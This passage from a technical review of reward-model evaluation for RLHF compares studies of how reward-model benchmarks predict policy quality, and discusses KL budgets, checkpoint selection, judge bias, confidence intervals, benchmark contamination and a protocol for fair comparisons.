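- **Training settings:** the KL coefficient and how the code estimates the divergence, the learning rate, the batch size, and the number of responses per prompt.
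- **Endings:** the end-of-text and padding tokens, the length limit, and the score for unfinished responses.
- **Selection:** the stopping rule, the number of runs, and how the team chose the reported checkpoint.
- **Seeds:** separate results for different reward-model and RL seeds, including failed runs.
- **Evaluation:** the test questions, sampling settings, number of repeats, and the judge's version and prompt.
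- **Software:** versions, hardware and number formats for generation and training, the measured mismatch between them, and any correction.

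## How can results from different studies be compared?

Most apparent disagreements between studies of reward models come from differences in which reward models the teams chose, how they trained the policies, and what they counted as an improvement. Many of the reported correlations are also based on so few reward models that chance could explain the differences between the correlations.

### The main studies side by side

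The table covers experiments that tested how well some property of a reward model predicts its usefulness. Most appear in earlier sections. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) is one addition. It compares CARE, a benchmark that tests cultural awareness, with M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, as predictors. The paper's r² is the share of the variation in results that a straight line explains.

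| Study | Starting policy | Reward models | Optimizer | Source of true quality | Outcome measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 10 | Best-of-N, and PPO without a KL penalty | Each reward model in turn as gold reward | Share of the gain from training on the gold reward | Accuracy correlates with results at 0.75 (best-of-N) and 0.61 (PPO) |
| *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 9 | DPO | 12,190 votes from users | Chatbot Arena rating | New benchmark correlates at 0.77, original RewardBench negatively |
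| Razin and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B after SFT | 6 | RLOO | ArmoRM | Gain in gold reward after one epoch | Reward variance correlates at 0.83, on-policy accuracy at −0.28 |
| Razin and colleagues | Six Pythia and Llama models | 4 | RLOO | ArmoRM | Gain in gold reward after one epoch | The best reward model depends on the policy |
| *RewardBench 2* | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven test suites | Average score | Benchmark correlates at 0.87 |
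| *RewardBench 2* | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 17 | PPO | Nine tests | Best checkpoint's average | Benchmark identifies weak reward models, but lineage matters more among good ones |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 17 | GRPO | Downstream tasks | Task performance | r² above 0.6 for CARE, below 0.1 for M-RewardBench |
| Shang and colleagues | Four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters | 13 | RLOO | ArmoRM | Gain in gold reward | Accuracy correlates at −0.21 to 0.34 |

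The studies disagree most about the original RewardBench. Its scores predicted results fairly well in the first study, but in the second, higher scores went with worse results. The first study's label-flipped reward models varied widely in quality, while the Chatbot Arena experiment used nine popular, high-performing models, which its designers expected to be the hardest to tell apart.

Testing reward models with a narrow range of benchmark scores weakens the correlation between those scores and policy quality, even if the benchmark is unchanged. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 across a wide range of reward models. If a team tests only models whose scores have a quarter of that spread, and everything else that affects the policies varies as before, the correlation drops to about 0.32. With nine such models, the measured correlation would be negative about one time in five.

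The two studies also used different prompts. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy and optimized the policies on the same RewardBench prompts, while Arena users asked whatever they liked.

Accuracy also correlates positively with policy performance in the experiments by Wen and colleagues but negatively in those by Razin and colleagues. Wen and colleagues' ten label-flipped models were otherwise alike, so an effect of accuracy was easiest to detect there. Razin and colleagues' negative correlations depend heavily on the artificial low-variance model. The results are compatible if accuracy helps when other properties stay the same.

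The last conflict is between two experiments that each trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models. In the PPO experiment, benchmark scores made little difference among decent reward models, while in the GRPO experiment, CARE scores predicted results well. The optimizer, prompts, reward models and tests all differed, so the cause is unclear. The difference between the correlations for CARE and M-RewardBench is easier to interpret. Both describe the same 17 policies, so the difference must come from what the benchmarks measure, not from the optimizer.

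### Gold rewards and human judges

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that a gold model is usually much larger than its proxies, to reflect that human preferences are more complex than a reward model can represent. In the later label-flipping experiment, however, all ten models had the same base model, so a proxy could in principle copy the gold reward exactly. That setup may miss errors that arise when a reward model is too simple for its target.

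ArmoRM, the gold reward in three rows of the table, was also one of the nine reward models in the Chatbot Arena experiment. The policy trained with it was rated 1189, compared with 1178 for the starting model, and four other reward models led to higher ratings. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* also tested ArmoRM on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and ArmoRM scored the correct one higher 61% of the time. A gain in ArmoRM's score is therefore only a rough guide to whether users would like the answers or whether the answers are correct. Shang and colleagues repeated their comparison with another gold reward and with a GPT judge and saw similar trends, so their conclusion depends less on ArmoRM.

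Human votes avoid this problem but are noisy. The Arena experiment collected about 190 votes for each pair of models, so each head-to-head win rate has a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points. The best policy's rating was 38 points higher than the starting model's, which corresponds to an expected win rate of only 55%, so the 190 votes between them couldn't have established that lead alone. The ratings are more precise, at about ±10 points, because each combines around 2,000 votes.

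### Equal steps or equal KL divergence

Wen and colleagues define a policy's shortfall by comparing it with the best possible policy at the same KL divergence. They couldn't measure this directly, since nobody knows the best policy and KL divergence is hard to control. Instead, they compared policies trained with identical settings.

Which of two reward models looks better can depend on whether they are compared after the same number of training steps or at the same KL divergence. Suppose that after 1,000 steps, the policy trained with reward model A has gained 0.30 in true quality at 16 nats, while the policy trained with B has gained 0.24 at 6 nats. A is better at equal steps, but if its policy had gained only 0.18 when it passed 6 nats, B is better at equal KL. A similar reversal may occur in the Pythia experiments, where reward models with widely spaced scores produced faster gains, but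 more accurate models reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

Comparing results at equal training steps is right for a team with a fixed compute budget. Comparing them at equal KL is more relevant to a team that wants to stay close to the starting policy, but it only makes sense if the studies use the same starting policy, optimizer and KL estimator.

A team can compare two reward models or training methods at equal KL by training policies with several KL coefficients for each, measuring every policy's true quality and KL divergence on the same held-out prompts, and plotting quality against KL to compare the two curves at a common KL value. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots reward against KL divergence in this way to compare a new training method with PPO. The reward doesn't rise steadily along the curves, which the paper attributes to substantial noise in training, so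 one run per coefficient may be too few to tell which curve is higher. A comparison between reward models also needs a quality measure independent of both, because each reward model would give higher scores to the policy trained on it.

### Final checkpoint or best checkpoint

*RewardBench 2* reports the best intermediate checkpoint. This suits a developer who can test the policy during training and stop at the right time, but it leaves out what happens afterward. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, it would have left out one policy's collapse. Reporting the best checkpoint may also partly explain why nine quite different reward models produced almost equally good policies in PPO.

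Best-of-N sampling raises the same issue, since the chosen response can get worse as N grows. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* therefore records both the highest average score at any N up to 32 and the score at N = 32. A large gap between them is a sign of overoptimization.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also favors lucky measurements. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score overstates that checkpoint's true score by about 1.5 points on average. With 20 checkpoints, the overstatement is about 1.9 points, so a reward model with more saved checkpoints gets an unfair advantage. A team can avoid most of this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another.

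### Average scores, win rates and style

A win rate measures how often one policy's answers beat another's, but not by how much. Suppose training raises the score of a policy's answers by 0.1 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other 40%. The new policy has a 60% win rate against the old one, but its average score is 0.14 lower. Win rates also depend on the opponent, so a 60% win rate against the starting policy isn't comparable to a 60% win rate against human-written answers.

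Results also depend on the judge's biases. Many teams now use length-controlled evaluation because users and reward models have a length bias, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). If the judge shares this bias, the reward model that encourages the most padding can look like the best one. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* illustrates the risk, preferring the correct answer in only 46% of pairs overall and 31% on coding problems, compared with 50% for random choice.

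Style control adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model that turns votes into ratings. If a policy wins 60% of comparisons, its log-odds of winning are 0.41. If its extra length contributes 0.30, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to an adjusted win rate of 53%. In the Arena experiment, accuracy on human votes predicted the style-controlled ratings slightly less well than the ordinary ones, while accuracy on checkable answers predicted both equally well. The adjustment can remove credit for an answer that is longer because it is more complete, so it is best to report both the raw and adjusted win rates.

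### How uncertain the correlations are

The 0.83 in the table (0.834 before rounding) is based on six reward models, a number that can be worked out from the published rank correlations. Razin and colleagues report Spearman correlations with the gain in training reward of 0.143 for on-policy accuracy and −0.943 for off-policy accuracy. Calculating these correlations from the properties of the five trained models and the artificial one, without the gold reward, gives exactly the same values.

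An approximate confidence interval for a Pearson correlation r uses Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ · log((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.834, z is 1.20 and its standard error is 1/√3 = 0.58. The 95% interval for z is 1.20 ± 1.13, or 0.07 to 2.33. Converting back gives a correlation between 0.07 and 0.98. The same calculation for other results gives:

| Result | Reward models | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
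|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance and gain in gold reward, Pythia-2.8B | 6 | 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.98 |
| The same, Pythia-1B | 6 | 0.41 | −0.60 to 0.92 |
| On-policy accuracy and gain in gold reward, Pythia-2.8B | 6 | −0.28 | −0.89 to 0.69 |
| Variance with accuracy, and gain in gold reward, Pythia-2.8B | 6 | 0.94 | 0.54 to 0.99 |
| New benchmark and Chatbot Arena rating | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
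| RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The two Pythia results for variance look very different but are compatible. The Spearman correlation of 0.714 for Pythia-2.8B is even weaker evidence, because putting six models in random order would produce a value at least that far from zero about 14% of the time.

These intervals are probably too narrow because they assume that the reward models are independent draws from a larger population. Razin and colleagues built their six for the experiment, and many of the 113 are closely related. The figure of 0.77 is also likely to be too high, because the team compared 12 metrics across 12 domains using only nine reward models, and the best predictors among so many are likely to look better than they are.

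The wide interval weakens one part of Razin and colleagues' argument, the practical claim that reward variance strongly predicts which ordinary reward model will work best. Six models are too few to establish how strong that link is or to show that it holds for reward models in general.

The correlation isn't needed for the theorems or for the claim that an accurate reward model can train a real language model slowly. That claim needs only one clear example, which the artificial low-variance reward model provides, based on three runs.

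### Error bars and paired comparisons

Recent guidance is to compare two models question by question. Suppose policy A answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly and policy B answers 67%. Treating the two scores as independent gives a difference of 3.0 ± 4.1 points, which could easily be noise. But if A alone is right on 6.5% of the questions and B alone on 3.5%, the paired difference is 3.0 ± 2.0 points. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both policies.

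*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a paper by Messing that found the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines to be 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about two thirds of the time. One cause of this false precision is treating several paraphrases of one question as independent evidence, so *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

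Comparing many models also raises the risk of finding differences that are due to chance. Nine models form 36 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold, about two pairs would look different even if all nine models were equally good. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed a public ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After correction for the 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking weren't statistically significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) handles pairing, groups of related questions and multiple comparisons in a single statistical model.

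None of these methods accounts for variation between training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two reward models' average scores has a 95% margin of about ±2.3 points with three runs per model, and about ±1.5 with five. With that much variation, the 1.2-point range among the nine successful reward models in the PPO experiment could be noise. The gap of 4.6 to 5.9 points between matched reward models of different lineages is less likely to be noise, although the experiment didn't measure variation between runs.

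### Reused prompts and familiar benchmarks

A reward-model benchmark can seem more predictive than it is if it includes prompts from the tests that later measure the policies. A reward model that has learned the right answers to those prompts will do well on the benchmark and also pick good answers in the downstream test, so the two scores will agree even if the reward model is poor on new prompts.

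*RewardBench 2* addresses this by using mostly unreleased prompts, and it reports no overlap with 20 widely used downstream tests. The Arena experiment used different math and general-knowledge questions for training than for the benchmark, but it drew most of its training prompts from the same pool of 50,000 Arena conversations as the benchmark's human votes. The benchmark's advantage may be smaller for a policy trained on other kinds of prompts.

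Developers can also tune reward models to a familiar benchmark without training on its questions. If they try many versions and release the highest-scoring one, they select partly for quirks of the test. *RewardBench 2* found that scores on the original RewardBench and the new version agreed less for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, which the team hadn't tuned to either benchmark. The paper treats this as a possible sign that other developers tuned their models to the original. Tuning could also have contributed to the negative correlation in the Arena experiment, though the narrow range of models is another explanation.

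New data help only for a while. RewardBench 2 has been public since 2025, so recent high scores on it should be treated with the same caution. Human votes are easier to renew, because a team can collect new ones from current users on current models.

### A fair comparison of two reward models

A fair test changes the reward model and keeps everything else the same:

1. Before training, choose equal steps or equal KL divergence as the main comparison, and decide how large a difference would matter.
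2. Start every run from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same prompts, optimizer and number of sampled responses. Put both reward models' scores on a common scale using the same responses from the starting policy.
3. Give both reward models the same tuning budget, including the same range of KL coefficients. Default settings can favor one side: those in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* had been optimized for PPO, its competitor.
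4. Train several policies with each reward model, and keep the failed runs in the results.
5. Save checkpoints at the same steps, select them on validation prompts, and report both the selected and final checkpoints on new prompts.
6. Use one judge that isn't related to either reward model. Hide which policy wrote each answer, show each pair in both orders, and report results with and without style control. Check a sample with people.
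7. Compare the answers prompt by prompt, and calculate the uncertainty across both prompts and training runs.

The Arena experiment is a good example of the second step. All nine reward models scored the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the random choice of which rank to reject was identical for all of them. Users then judged all the trained policies during the same six days.

Another useful check is a comparison that should show no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this by comparing two samples from the same model. For reward models, researchers can train two sets of policies with the same reward model but different seeds. If the two sets' scores differ as much as those of policies trained with different reward models, the experiment can't distinguish the reward models.
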